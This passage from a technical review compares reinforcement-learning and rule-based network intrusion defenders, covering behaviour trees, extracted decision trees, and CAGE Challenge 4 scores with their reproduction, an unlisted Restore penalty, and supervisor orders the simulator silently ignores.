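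The defenders faced three scripted attackers. The novice relies largely on guessing passwords, scans noisily, and gives up its access after one stop. The experienced attacker mixes password guessing with software exploits and gives up after two stops. The expert uses only software exploits and gives up after three. The trained defenders prevented nearly every intrusion and seldom stopped before one had begun. They scored much better than Snort, a widely used intrusion prevention tool, better than a rule that stops at any alert, and nearly as well as an ideal defender that knows exactly when the intrusion starts. They were more likely to stop too early against the experienced and expert attackers, whose alert counts mostly overlap with those of a network under no attack.

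In this test, restricting the search to readable threshold rules shortened learning without measurably lowering the best achievable score. PPO, which trained a neural network on the same problem, also came close to the optimum but took longer because it searches a larger set of policies. The test conditions were favourable, though, because Hammar and Stadler trained a separate defender for each attacker and gave it exactly the number of stops that the attacker required, which no operator knows in advance.

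A readable threshold also helps only as far as the operator can trust the belief compared with it. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) applies a similar rule to a case study of the casino company MGM Resorts. A single alert about a suspicious login identity raises the belief from 2 percent to 37.9 percent, past a threshold of 21.9 percent. These figures imply that the alert is about thirty times more likely during an attack than otherwise. If it were only ten times more likely, the belief would reach 17 percent and the defender would do nothing, so the outcome depends on this estimate as well as on the threshold. The belief may also be hard to keep current. *ADAPTD* (2026) describes a belief-based defender that can hand an incident to an emergency response team, and notes that collecting alerts from several subnetworks may make the belief hard to maintain on a real system.

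### What "stop" leaves out

On Hammar and Stadler's copy of the network, each of the defender's three "stop" actions does something different. The first revokes all user certificates, which recovers accounts the intruder has taken over. The second drops traffic from IP addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged. The third blocks all incoming traffic at the gateway, which ends both the intrusion and the service.

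Because the order of actions never changes, anyone who knows it can tell which action each stop in a log triggered by counting the stops. The fixed order restricts the defender's choices more than it obscures the log. The expert attacker doesn't guess passwords, so revoking certificates probably achieves little against it, yet the defender has to revoke them before it can change the firewall. With one action per 30-second step, the gateway closes at least a minute after the first stop.

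The model also treats different measures alike. Revoking every certificate and blocking a few addresses each forfeit one step's reward for maintaining service, although staff who lose their certificates may be locked out until they get new ones. Neither measure changes the state of the intrusion in the model, which continues until the defender's last stop. A stop also has no target, because b is a probability for the whole network and does not indicate which server the intruder is on. By itself, "stop" specifies none of the six parts of an action's meaning. In *From Reconnaissance to Response*, crossing the threshold starts extra monitoring in the MGM example but isolates the system in the general description, so a reader who knows the exact trigger may still be unsure what follows.

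Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that their defender learns when to act but not which measure to take. They suggest training a second policy to choose the measure.

When the defender can see everything, the decision rule can be very short. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) models a system that is normal, under attack or failed, and a defender that can wait, defend or reset. There are 27 possible rules, one for each way of assigning an action to each condition. If the detectors are perfect, which real ones are not, the best rule is always one of three. All three wait while the system is normal and reset it after a failure. They differ only in whether to wait, defend or reset during an attack, so an operator could memorise any of them.

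Other models give each component its own action. In *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025), the defender decides separately for each copy of a service whether to recover it. Its belief must cover every combination of safe and compromised copies. With ten copies, that belief consists of 1,024 probabilities instead of one, so a single threshold can't separate the beliefs that call for acting from those that call for waiting.

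Stadler's later work moved in the same direction. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a defender for an industrial plant with two water tanks. The defender has seven choices: wait, reset one of three control-room computers, reset one of two tank processes, or reset everything. An operator who sees "reset" with a named computer knows where the defender acted, although "reset" still covers a reboot, new credentials and a new network address. The decision rule, however, is now a neural network trained with PPO, and the better version uses estimated probabilities for thousands of possible plant states.

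In tests on a working copy of the plant, this version performed nearly as well as a defender that could see the true state, for three types of attack. Its actions are clearer to the operator than those of Hammar and Stadler's defender, but it doesn't give the operator a threshold. Le and Stadler also assume that resets take effect immediately, and they leave operational safety to later work, which matters where resetting a process can interrupt production.

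### Neural networks inside a behaviour tree

*Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) kept the neural networks and put a readable structure around them, called a behaviour tree. A behaviour tree is a kind of flowchart that designers of robots and video games use for switching between tasks. At each time step, the program makes one pass through the tree, called a tick, starting at the root and trying the branches from left to right. Every node reports Success, Failure or Running (started but not finished). A Sequence node runs its children in order and fails if one of them fails. A Fallback node tries its children in order until one succeeds. The nodes at the ends of the branches either check a condition (names ending in "?") or carry out a task (names ending in "!").

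On the CAGE Challenge 2 network, the behaviour tree starts each tick by checking whether the attacker has changed strategy. If so, it selects the controller trained against the new strategy. The controller then chooses an action, and further conditions determine whether the analysis, decoy or mitigation branch handles it.

| Node | Task | Simulator actions | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotSelectStrategy? | Checks whether the current strategy still fits | None | A neural network that reads the last five observations |
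| SelectStrategy! | Switches to the matching controller | None | The attacker strategy that this network recognises |
| GetMetaAction! | Chooses the operation | None directly | A neural network, one for each known attacker |
| GetAnalysisAction! | Gathers information | Monitor, Analyse | The controller's choice |
| GetDetectorAction! | Places a decoy | Decoy | A fixed rule for each host |
| GetMitigateAction! | Stops the intruder | Remove, Restore | The controller's choice |

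The trees are called "evolving" because Potteiger and colleagues generated their structure with genetic programming, which recombines and mutates candidate trees and keeps the better ones. They did this in a simplified game where a firefighter uses drones and fire retardant to contain a fire on a ten-node network. The score rewarded visibility and penalised burnt nodes and large trees. The best evolved tree scored −19.45, the same as an expert's handwritten tree, so the search saved the work of writing a tree by hand but did not improve the score.

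For the tests on the CAGE network, Potteiger and colleagues trained the controllers with the method used by CardiffUni, the team that won the competition. Against the two standard attackers, B-line and Meander, the behaviour tree scored slightly below CardiffUni's original defender. They then wrote an attacker that starts as Meander and switches to B-line at some point between steps 10 and 30. CardiffUni's defender identifies the attacker in the first three steps and does not update that identification afterwards.

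| Defender | Average score against the switching attacker |
|---|---|
| CardiffUni, one strategy per episode | −32.03 |
| Tree with the learned strategy switch | −19.56 |
| Tree that the simulator tells when the attacker switches | −17.84 |

The learned switch closed about 88 percent of the gap between CardiffUni's defender and the tree with perfect information. The improvement comes from detecting the change of strategy, which a program without a behaviour tree could also do, but Potteiger and colleagues did not test the same switch outside a tree. Their results suggest that the readable structure reduces performance only slightly, since the only loss they found was a small one against the standard attackers.

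### Predicting the next action from the tree

Potteiger and colleagues argue that the tree explains the defender's operations because a live display shows, for instance, when the defender changes strategy or deploys a decoy. They did not test this with operators. Whether the display would help someone predict the next action depends on where the neural networks are in the tree.

The controller's network selects a kind of action before the tree reaches the branches for analysis, decoys and mitigation, and the conditions on those branches only check which kind it selected. An operator can follow the path exactly and still not know why the tick went to mitigation instead of analysis, or what would have changed the outcome.

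Even an operator who knew the next branch in advance could not predict the exact action. The controller chooses from 52 actions on nine hosts. If the operator knew that the next tick would end in mitigation, 18 possibilities would remain, Remove or Restore on each host. Half of them interrupt users, so the label "mitigate" doesn't show the distinction that mattered most in the previous section. Decoys are more predictable, because a fixed rule picks the type of decoy once the controller has chosen a host.

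The strategy label is more useful. If the display shows that the defender has switched to its B-line controller, the operator knows that it has classified the attacker as one heading straight for the Operational Server. This partly explains the actions that follow, and the operator can compare it with other evidence. However, the label is limited by the list of strategies, because the network has to label every attacker as either Meander or B-line, even one that follows neither.

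Hammar and Stadler's rule makes the defender far easier to predict. When the belief is 0.11, an operator knows that the defender will do nothing yet, and that a second batch of similar alerts will push the belief over the threshold and lead the defender to revoke the certificates. Such specific predictions are possible because the defender has so few actions to choose from.

A behaviour tree could give operators firmer guarantees about the defender's behaviour if designers placed readable conditions before the network's choice takes effect. For example, if a condition blocked Restore on a payroll server during working hours, the operator could rule that action out without understanding the network, though the rest of the defender's behaviour would remain opaque.

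### A monitor for unfamiliar situations

The controllers learned from a limited range of attacks, so it would help to know when an incident falls outside that range. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, added a monitor to the tree to detect this. They ran the defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each standard attacker and recorded every transition, meaning the observation, the defender's action and the next observation. During operation, the monitor looks up the latest transition and flags it if it never occurred in the recorded data or if its estimated probability there was at or below a threshold.

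| Threshold | Flagged episodes against Meander, out of 1,000 | Flagged episodes against B-line, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The defender had trained against these attackers, so every flag was in effect a false alarm. Even a threshold of one in 100,000 made the monitor useless, and Samaddar and colleagues set it to 0. Each flag now means that the combination never occurred in training. But a transition that occurred once in a million recorded steps counts as familiar, although the controller can hardly have learned much from it.

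When the attacker switched from Meander to B-line, the monitor raised a flag at the next step. It also detected a switch to a strategy the defender had no controller for, and flagged many more transitions per episode in that case.

Samaddar and colleagues write that a trustworthy defender should pass unfamiliar situations to human experts, but their tree responds to a flag without involving a person. A node called GetSafeAction! runs Restore on the affected host. In the simulator, this works well after a switch between known strategies. The defender restores the host, changes controller one step later, and sees at most two unfamiliar transitions per episode. Without the restoration, the unfamiliar states continue.

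On a real network, new software or an unusual working day can also produce transitions missing from the training data, and the tree would respond by resetting someone's machine. Against an unknown attacker, every further flag would trigger another Restore. The name "GetSafeAction!" is misleading, because Restore is among the most disruptive actions the defender has. A node that paused the defender and alerted an analyst would have fitted the stated aim better, and because the tree is modular, a designer could swap it in without retraining the controllers.

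### Guessing what the attacker just did

In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (June 2026) extended the tree with nodes that estimate the attacker's most recent action. The nodes use the observations before and after that action, and the defender's action in the same step. They output an action type with a subnet and a host, such as an exploit against a particular enterprise server.

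| Attacker | Correct to the host | Correct to the subnet |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | 95.28% | 99.82% |
| Meander | 77.71% | 97.49% |
| Meander, then B-line | 83.83% | 95.85% |

The estimated target host was correct least often for Meander, because Meander chooses its targets more randomly. If the tree has no model for the attacker's strategy, a node called PolicyNotFound! stores the transitions for later study. This is more cautious than an automatic Restore. Training required the attacker's true actions, which Samaddar and colleagues took from the simulator. A defender of a real network would need recordings of attacks with each step labelled.

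The display could now pair an action with an apparent reason, for example "Restore, Enterprise0" next to the estimate "exploit on Enterprise0". This could help an analyst judge whether the response was sensible, but it doesn't explain the defender's choice, because the controller never receives the estimate. An analyst who took the estimate as the reason would often be right, but only because both networks read the same alerts, and would have no warning when the two disagreed. Using the estimates to train better defenders is future work.

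The two strategy labels will also become outdated. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, gave the attacker a denial-of-service action and a stealthy exploit that the simulator reports only 10 percent of the time, instead of 95 percent. No script existed for using these well, so they trained new attackers with a behaviour tree that rewards the attacker for each stage it completes. Retraining the defenders against these attackers made them more robust to the new methods, and they remained effective against Meander and B-line. But a learned attacker has no agreed name, so a label for its strategy is less informative to an operator than "B-line".

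### Extracting a rule from a trained network

Another approach trains the network as usual, then fits a decision tree that imitates it. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions about the observation, with an action at each leaf. Unlike the behaviour tree, it has no network inside it, so an operator can trace every choice.

*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) uses a tree to stand in for a neural network that defends a simulated computer network. The simulation has four local networks, each with ten workstations and a server, plus a single data server to protect. The defender can scan a whole local network or scan and clean one machine. The paper describes the tree as easy to interpret, unlike the neural network.

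An attempt in September 2026 failed on a more realistic network of 37 virtual machines. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad et al., 2026) describes the test, which ran in a cyber range, a facility for rehearsing attacks on real software. The defender, Vejde, is a graph neural network that takes as input each asset's type, its connections and the alerts concerning it, but not the machines' names. It can therefore protect a network without retraining after someone adds or removes machines, a property Nyberg and colleagues call "inductive".

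Nyberg and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate Vejde, but its inputs were tied to particular machines. It could test for an alert on the payroll server, but not for an alert on any server that shares a network with a compromised machine. They concluded that the tree did not fully represent what Vejde had learned. They suggest that inductive logic programming, which learns general rules containing variables, might produce a readable list or tree, but they did not try it. The failure of one simple implementation doesn't show that extraction is impossible. It does show a conflict between two things operators want, a defender that can cope with a changing network and a rule they can read, because an ordinary decision tree cannot express the flexibility such a defender needs.

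Extraction can also lower performance, though the best figures on this come from outside security. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted networks trained on standard control tasks into trees of at most 1,024 leaves. On simple tasks the trees nearly matched the networks, with an average reward of 488 against 500 for balancing a pole on a cart. On harder tasks they fell well short, with 5,023 against 8,898 for a simulated running cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 for a two-legged walker. In one version of a moon-landing task, the tree outscored its network, 233 to 149.

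Nobody can keep 1,024 leaves in mind, so Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their best method removes the least visited nodes, runs the shortened tree again, and keeps the change only if the reward stays above a set minimum. In another version of the moon-landing task, the results were uneven:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
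| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The 32-leaf tree scored better than the 116-leaf tree, but rewards varied so much between episodes that small differences in the table mean little. On most tasks, reward declined as the trees shrank and dropped sharply beyond some point. Ringer and Tokic caution that leaf count is only a proxy for how well people understand a tree, and call for user studies. A long tree with familiar questions may be easier to read than a short one with obscure ones.

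Pruning by visit count needs particular care in security. Ringer and Tokic found that some rarely visited nodes are crucial to the reward, so they check the reward after each cut. On a network that is rarely attacked, the branches that respond to an intrusion are among the least visited. If the test period includes few attacks, the method could cut those branches without a visible drop in reward.

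### A readable rule in the cyber range

Nyberg and colleagues also tested a defender whose rule anyone can read. Whenever an alert indicates an attack on a machine, it takes a measure against that machine. All the defenders had the same two commands: power a machine off, or block its traffic to other subnets. In each two-hour test, an automated attacker either took the fastest path to the payroll server or explored more widely. The cost combined the harm from compromised machines with the loss of machines that the defender had disabled. These are the averages with simulated employees at work on the network:

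| Defender | Cost against the exploring attacker | Cost against the direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Written rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Vejde | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Vejde, trained with false and missing alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The written rule is completely predictable, but it defended poorly because it disabled machines in response to false alarms caused by employees. It still did better than the plain version of Vejde, so an unreadable network is not necessarily better. Training with unreliable alerts made Vejde more reluctant to act, and it then did better than the written rule. Against the direct attacker, doing nothing worked better than every automated defender.

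The five people had experience in reading logs, and worked from an alert dashboard and a simple form for sending the two commands. They were much better than the automated defenders at recognising false alarms. Their average costs are rough, because only three of them faced the direct attacker and two the exploring one, but the gap to the automated defenders is large. People did well with the same short list of commands, so the list cannot explain the automated defenders' high costs.

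Several problems in the experiments came from the commands themselves. The first version of the traffic block also cut the machine off from the monitoring server, so the defender stopped receiving alerts from any machine it had isolated. The researchers had planned a command for deleting user accounts, but the attacker usually took over the root account, and deleting that broke the machine. Some commands never ran because a message queue was full, and confirming execution is difficult when the command switches off the machine that would have to reply. The scoring still counted a measure as active as soon as the defender sent it. An operator who could read the rule perfectly would have known which command the defender would send, but not that it would stop the machine's alerts or fail to run.

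## CAGE Challenge 4: does a structured defender score worse?

H-MARL Expert and KEEP are the two reference defenders for the simulator CAGE Challenge 4. H-MARL Expert uses a readable written rule to decide what kind of response an incident needs, and neural networks to pick the action and the host. KEEP uses a neural network for the whole decision. Comparing their scores gives some evidence of how much this kind of structure lowers a defender's score, if at all.

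### Five defenders on a changing network

CAGE Challenge 4 succeeds the competition simulator described earlier. The competition ran from February to May 2024 (CAGE Challenge, 2024). Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues built the simulator to test teams of defenders, because a single defender scales poorly to a large company network (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, 2025).

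Five agents defend seven subnets, with four agents defending one each and the fifth defending three. Every episode starts with a new layout of 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user computers per subnet. The attacker begins in a contractor's network that no agent can defend. According to the challenge's documentation, *CAGE Challenge 4*, simulated users work on every machine, set off false alarms, and sometimes let the attacker in by falling for phishing or installing unapproved software.

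Actions now take time, and an agent cannot start another until the current one has finished. Blocking or allowing traffic between subnets takes one step, Analyse and Decoy take two, Remove takes three and Restore takes five. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the team loses points when users cannot work and when the attacker disrupts a critical industrial service. All five agents receive the same reward, so each agent's reward depends partly on events in subnets it can neither see nor change. A team that does nothing loses about 6,593 points per episode.

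### KEEP and H-MARL Expert

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) presents the design behind KEEP, which represents the network as a graph with hosts as nodes and their connections as links. An action is a function applied to a host, such as Restore(host), or to a link, such as blocking traffic between two subnets. The same functions apply to any host that joins the network, so the defender needs no retraining. The neural network combines each host's features with those of its neighbours, gives every possible action a probability, and draws one according to those probabilities. King and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to translate these simple actions into real security rules.

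H-MARL Expert comes from Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*. An agent in this simulator has between 92 and 242 actions to choose from, and Singh and colleagues sort them into three named sub-tasks. Investigate covers Analyse and Decoy, Recover covers Remove and Restore, and Control Traffic covers blocking and allowing traffic. Each sub-task has its own neural network, called a sub-policy, and a master policy decides which sub-policy acts. The version with the best published score uses only Investigate and Recover, and makes each decision in four stages:

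1. The agent updates its memory of alerts. The simulator reports an alert once and then drops it, so the agent keeps each one until a recovery action has dealt with it.
2. The master policy applies a written rule: if any host in the agent's area shows an indicator of compromise, choose Recover, and otherwise choose Investigate. An indicator is a malicious file on the host, or a record that the host tried to use a decoy.
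3. A filter passes on only the information that the chosen sub-policy needs. Recover, for example, receives the hosts with clear indicators and not every alert.
4. The sub-policy picks the action and the host.

During training, the rule stays fixed and each sub-policy learns only from the steps where the rule selected it. In a variant called H-MARL Meta, Singh and colleagues then freeze the trained sub-policies and train a neural network to replace the written rule.

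An operator can therefore check why H-MARL Expert moved from investigation to recovery. This was impossible with the behaviour tree in the previous section, where a neural network made that choice. But H-MARL Expert still uses a neural network to decide between Remove and Restore, so the operator cannot read the reason for the choice that matters most to the host's users.

### The written rule against learned alternatives

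Singh and colleagues proposed several measures for security staff because a single reward figure is hard to interpret. These include the share of hosts without an intruder and recovery precision, which is the share of recovery actions aimed at infected hosts. They compared their defenders with a "decentralized" defender that has no sub-tasks, in which each agent's network chooses from all of its actions. All four defenders had the same extended observations, and the results are averages over 100 episodes against the simulator's standard attacker.

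| Defender | Choice of sub-task | Reward | Clean hosts | Recovery precision | Disruptions of the critical service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | Written rule | −129.53 | 81% | 73% | 0.88 |
| H-MARL Meta | Learned after the sub-policies | −181.62 | 77% | 61% | 1.14 |
| H-MARL Collective | Learned together with the sub-policies | −255.56 | 85% | 37% | 1.93 |
| MARL Decentralized | No sub-tasks | −180 | 77% | 27% | 1.54 |

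The defender with the readable rule scored best. It also beat the decentralized defender by 66 to 110 points against three other attackers: a stealthy one, an aggressive one, and one that concentrates on the critical service. H-MARL Meta has the same sub-policies but only matched the decentralized defender's reward, so splitting the task didn't raise the reward by itself. H-MARL Meta's master policy did train three to five times faster.

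The extra measures show differences that don't appear in the reward. H-MARL Meta and the decentralized defender have almost the same reward, but 61 percent of Meta's recoveries hit an infected host, compared with 27 percent of the decentralized defender's. No single measure is enough to compare the defenders, since H-MARL Collective kept the most hosts clean but had by far the worst reward.

Written rules work well here partly because the right rule is obvious. When Singh and colleagues added the Control Traffic action, they had no clear rule for when to use it, since blocking traffic stops both the attacker and the users. Their rule was to recover if there were indicators of compromise, and otherwise to choose Investigate 75 percent of the time and Control Traffic 25 percent. Training with this rule was unstable, and a learned master policy did better than the written one.

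An earlier defender for CAGE Challenge 2 also had a simple rule at its top level. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, trained one sub-agent against each of the two standard attackers, B-line and Meander, and used a controller to choose between them. Their handwritten rule classified an attacker as Meander if it scanned two different hosts within the first four steps. Both this rule and a learned controller identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes, and the complete defenders scored about the same with either. The sub-agents' labels describe the attacker, so an operator learns less from them about the coming response than from "Recover".

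### Same action names, different structure

KEEP and H-MARL Expert both choose among named actions such as "Restore, host 13", so comparing them gives no evidence on whether readable actions reduce performance. The comparison does test the effect of structure, but it can't isolate that effect because the two defenders also differ in their observations, neural networks and training.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) came closer to testing the actions themselves. Its defender, TERLA, has five actions with plain-language descriptions, including "Re-image the most compromised host" and "Check for malware on the least compromised host". A separate program then finds the target by ranking hosts with both suspicious processes and suspicious connections highest, then those with only suspicious processes, then those with only suspicious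 connections. An operator with the same alerts could work out which host the action would affect.

TERLA defended the network as well as an ordinary PPO agent that had the full list of host actions, and it used its actions more efficiently. Dudman and Bull also replaced the observation encoder, so some of the result may be due to that change. The action descriptions can mislead, because "most compromised" refers to alerts. When no host has raised an alert, all hosts tie, and the published rule appears to pick the first on the list.

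### Reproducing the scores

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, ran the released versions of both reference defenders again. Both published scores fell within the range they found:

| Defender | Published score | Reproduced score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

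The structured defender scores about 60 points better on this benchmark. For a closer comparison, Rice and colleagues ran both defenders on the same 100 episodes. KEEP scored −187.32 and H-MARL Expert scored −136.43, a gap of 50.89 points.

Most of that gap comes from a penalty that the reward tables in the challenge's README do not list. The simulator deducts one point for every Restore the team orders. KEEP ordered 77.46 Restores per episode and H-MARL Expert ordered 37.20, so the penalty accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points. The remaining 10.6 points come from everything else in the score, including users' lost work and the disruption of the critical service.

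The penalty itself is reasonable. A comment in the code describes it as a flat amount for the host's downtime, and Singh and colleagues mention a penalty for actions like Restore. The omission matters because readers take a score to measure how well a defender stops intruders, and 41.4 percent of KEEP's loss comes from the penalty for its own Restores. The omission can also make published results incomparable. HC-MARL, another hierarchical defender, has a reported loss of 146.2 points, but its published action counts show about 230 Restores per episode. The penalty for those Restores alone would exceed the reported loss. Rice and colleagues conclude that either the score leaves out the penalty or the scored runs used far fewer Restores.

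The charge for Restore explains KEEP's lower score, but not why KEEP restores twice as often. It also explains less of the score gap when intrusions do more damage. Rice and colleagues wrote a harsher attacker, Wrecker, which gains administrator rights faster, returns to hosts it already controls, and spends most of its time there disrupting services. KEEP scored −1,115.65 against Wrecker, and H-MARL Expert scored −842.76. Their Restore counts differ by about 33, so the charge explains only about an eighth of this 273-point gap.

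### The part played by chance

KEEP draws its actions at random from the probabilities its network produces, so the same episode can turn out differently each time. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times through the same 100 episodes, changing only these random draws. Scores for the same episode varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the episodes themselves differed in difficulty by only 21.03. The share of the variation that comes from KEEP's own draws, and from the way the attacker and users then respond, is

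59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 0.889

or 88.9 percent. A few extreme episodes contribute much of this, and without the five most variable ones the share falls to 72 percent.

The average over 100 episodes is steadier, with a standard error of about 6.3 points for KEEP. That is small enough to separate KEEP from H-MARL Expert when the Restore charge is included. Without the charge, the gap shrinks to 10.6 points, which is less than twice the standard error and could easily be chance. Two runs of the identical KEEP policy differed by as much as 14.9 points.

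Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues fixed faults in the released training program, then trained KEEP from scratch with three random seeds. The three defenders ended at −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. The best matched the released version, and the worst was 127 points below the best, more than twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The comparison is therefore evidence about two particular trained defenders, and much weaker evidence about graph-based and hierarchical designs in general.

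KEEP's randomness also limits how well anyone could predict its actions. An operator might prefer a defender that always does the same thing in the same situation, but when Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22.

### Rules that a person can read in full

Hand-written defenders are the most readable kind, because the rule that selects each action is available in full. On the competition's final leaderboard, KEEP came fifth of 14 with −193.68, and the winner scored −113.81. King and colleagues describe KEEP as the highest-placed entry that was not heuristic, which means the four above it relied on hand-written rules. None of those four teams released its code, so nobody else can rerun their defenders. The leaderboard's script also added up the rewards reported by each team's own software, and that software could alter the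 rewards.

Rice and colleagues wrote several rule-based defenders as experimental controls, not as proposals for how to defend a network. The simplest, R2, analyses a host after its first alert and restores it after the second, or as soon as a malicious file is confirmed. R2d does the same and uses spare time to place a decoy on every server. R4tn places up to three decoys on each host. RT reads the true state of the network, which no real defender could do, and restores any compromised host, at most once in 30 steps.

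All the scores for these rules are against Wrecker, so they cannot be compared with the −191 and −131 above. All but one also include help from a scripted supervisor, which has access to the true state of the network and orders Restores on compromised hosts, at most one every 32 steps for each agent. The supervisor either sent orders at once or waited until the agent was free. This matters because the simulator ignores orders to a busy agent, as the next section discusses.

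| Defender, against Wrecker | No supervisor | Supervisor, orders sent at once | Supervisor, orders held until the agent is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −1,115.65 | −663.38 | −490.72 |
| H-MARL Expert | −842.76 | −744.22 | −427.96 |
| R2 | Not reported | −949.63 | −372.64 |
| R2d | Not reported | Not reported | −380.56 |
| R4tn | Not reported | −1,193.23 | −413.37 |
| RT (knows the true state) | −274.88 (own orders held) | Not reported | −276.91 |

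When orders were held, all three alert-based rules scored better than both learned defenders with the same supervisor. This is encouraging for readable rules, but the supervisor's perfect information contributes to all of these scores, and without a run of R2 alone it is unclear how much of the −372.64 is due to R2. When orders were sent immediately, the ranking reversed. That comparison is unfair to the rules, because KEEP and H-MARL Expert check whether an agent is busy before they act. The rule defenders in those runs did not, and they lost many of their own orders too.

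RT's score shows how much a defender could gain from better information. RT is a simple rule that uses only one kind of action, but with access to the true state it lost about a quarter as many points as KEEP alone.

### Right more often without a better score

An operator would probably judge a defender by how often its interventions were justified, but "recovery precision" can mean different things. Rice and colleagues measured the precision of KEEP's Restores against the standard attacker as 45.6 percent when a Restore counted as correct if an intruder was on the host just before it completed, and 71.6 percent when it counted as correct if the host had raised an alert since its last recovery. Alerts are a weak guide to intrusions, because at any moment about 38 percent of the defended hosts had one outstanding and only 28.5 percent of those hosts held an intruder. The comparison published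 with ACDZero, a defender based on tree search, gives KEEP's precision as 61 percent but doesn't define a correct recovery, so a reader can't tell what that figure measures.

On the stricter measure, a Restore on a randomly chosen host would be correct about 19 percent of the time, so KEEP chooses its Restore targets much better than chance. Its Removes are correct only 24.1 percent of the time. Together, its Restores and Removes are correct 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for H-MARL Expert when Rice and colleagues ran Singh and colleagues' own scoring program. The two scoring programs differ slightly, but the gap is large. Someone who reads "Restore" or "Remove" in H-MARL Expert's log can usually assume an intruder was on the host, but that assumption is usually wrong for KEEP.

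Higher precision need not bring a higher score. Rice and colleagues placed a rule over KEEP that reads the true state and restores a host whenever an intruder is on it, with no limit on how often. Even this combination was correct only 65.2 percent of the time, because KEEP still acted whenever the rule found nothing to restore, and its Restores at those moments were mostly mistaken. The following figures, against the standard attacker and with the rule's orders held until the agent was free, come from their results and from simple arithmetic on them:

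| Per episode | KEEP alone | KEEP with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restores | 77 | 114 |
| Restores on compromised hosts | 35 | 75 |
| Restores on clean hosts | 42 | 40 |
| Restore charge | 77.5 | 114.4 |
| All other losses | 109.9 | 78.5 |
| Score | −187.3 | −192.8 |

The rule more than doubled the number of useful Restores and reduced the other losses by 31.4 points. But the simulator deducted 36.9 points for the 37 additional Restores, so the combination finished 5.5 points behind, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When the rule's orders went out at once, the agents carried out exactly the same actions, but the score fell to −520.29 because the simulator also deducted points for hundreds of orders it ignored.

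The rule acted only when it was certain of an intruder, so p was 1 in the first section's condition, p × L > C. Each additional Restore still saved only about 0.85 points on average, less than its charge of 1. Some of the standard attacker's intrusions therefore do too little damage to justify a Restore, even when the defender is right about them. Wrecker's intrusions do far more damage, and against it a similar rule limited to one order every 32 steps more than halved KEEP's losses.

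## CAGE Challenge 4: when a supervisor's orders are not carried out

The orders that the simulator ignored in the last experiment were readable. Each one named an action, Restore, and a host with an intruder on it. The rule sent about 402 Restore orders per episode, and the agents carried out about 74. Rice and colleagues had built their test equipment to measure what a human supervisor adds to a learned defender, but they first had to find out which of a supervisor's orders the agents carry out.

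### How an order disappears

A directive is an action requested of an agent, whether or not the agent carries it out. An intervention is a directive that comes from a supervisor instead of the agent's own policy. On every step, the simulator's controller takes one directive for each agent and checks that it is valid. If the agent isn't still working on an earlier action, the controller starts the new one. Otherwise, the directive is lost, because the code has no instruction for handling it. The controller doesn't queue the directive, and it reports no error because the directive has already passed the validity check.

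Suppose an agent starts restoring host A at step 100. Restore takes five steps, so the agent will finish at step 104. At step 102 the supervisor finds an intruder on host B, which the same agent defends, and orders a Restore there. The simulator discards the order but still deducts a point for it, and records the agent's action at step 102 as "Sleep". The agent's observation for that step includes a success flag, which can be true, false, unknown or in progress, according to CAGE Challenge's *Taking an Action*. Here the flag is "in progress". The supervisor could easily take this to mean that host B is being restored, but it refers to the Restore on host A.

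The challenge's documentation, *CAGE Challenge 4*, states that agents "must wait until their action is completed" and that nobody can cancel an action once an agent has chosen it. It doesn't mention what happens to a directive that arrives before the current action finishes. When someone raised the matter in April 2024, the challenge's lead replied that the simulator ignores additional actions while a defending agent is executing one, and the maintainers closed the report as intended behaviour. Rice and colleagues consider the design sound, but they object to the lack of an error message and to the documentation's description of the observation format, which omits the flag that shows an agent is busy.

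KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their code reads that flag and sends nothing useful to a busy agent. An intervention comes from outside the defender, so it bypasses this check. In their first month of experiments, Rice and colleagues sent interventions without reading the flag, and drew several conclusions that they later had to withdraw.

The problem can arise only where actions take more than one step. In CAGE Challenge 2 every action finished within a single step, so no agent was ever busy. Rice and colleagues make no claim about simulators that don't use this controller.

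### Orders sent at once and orders held

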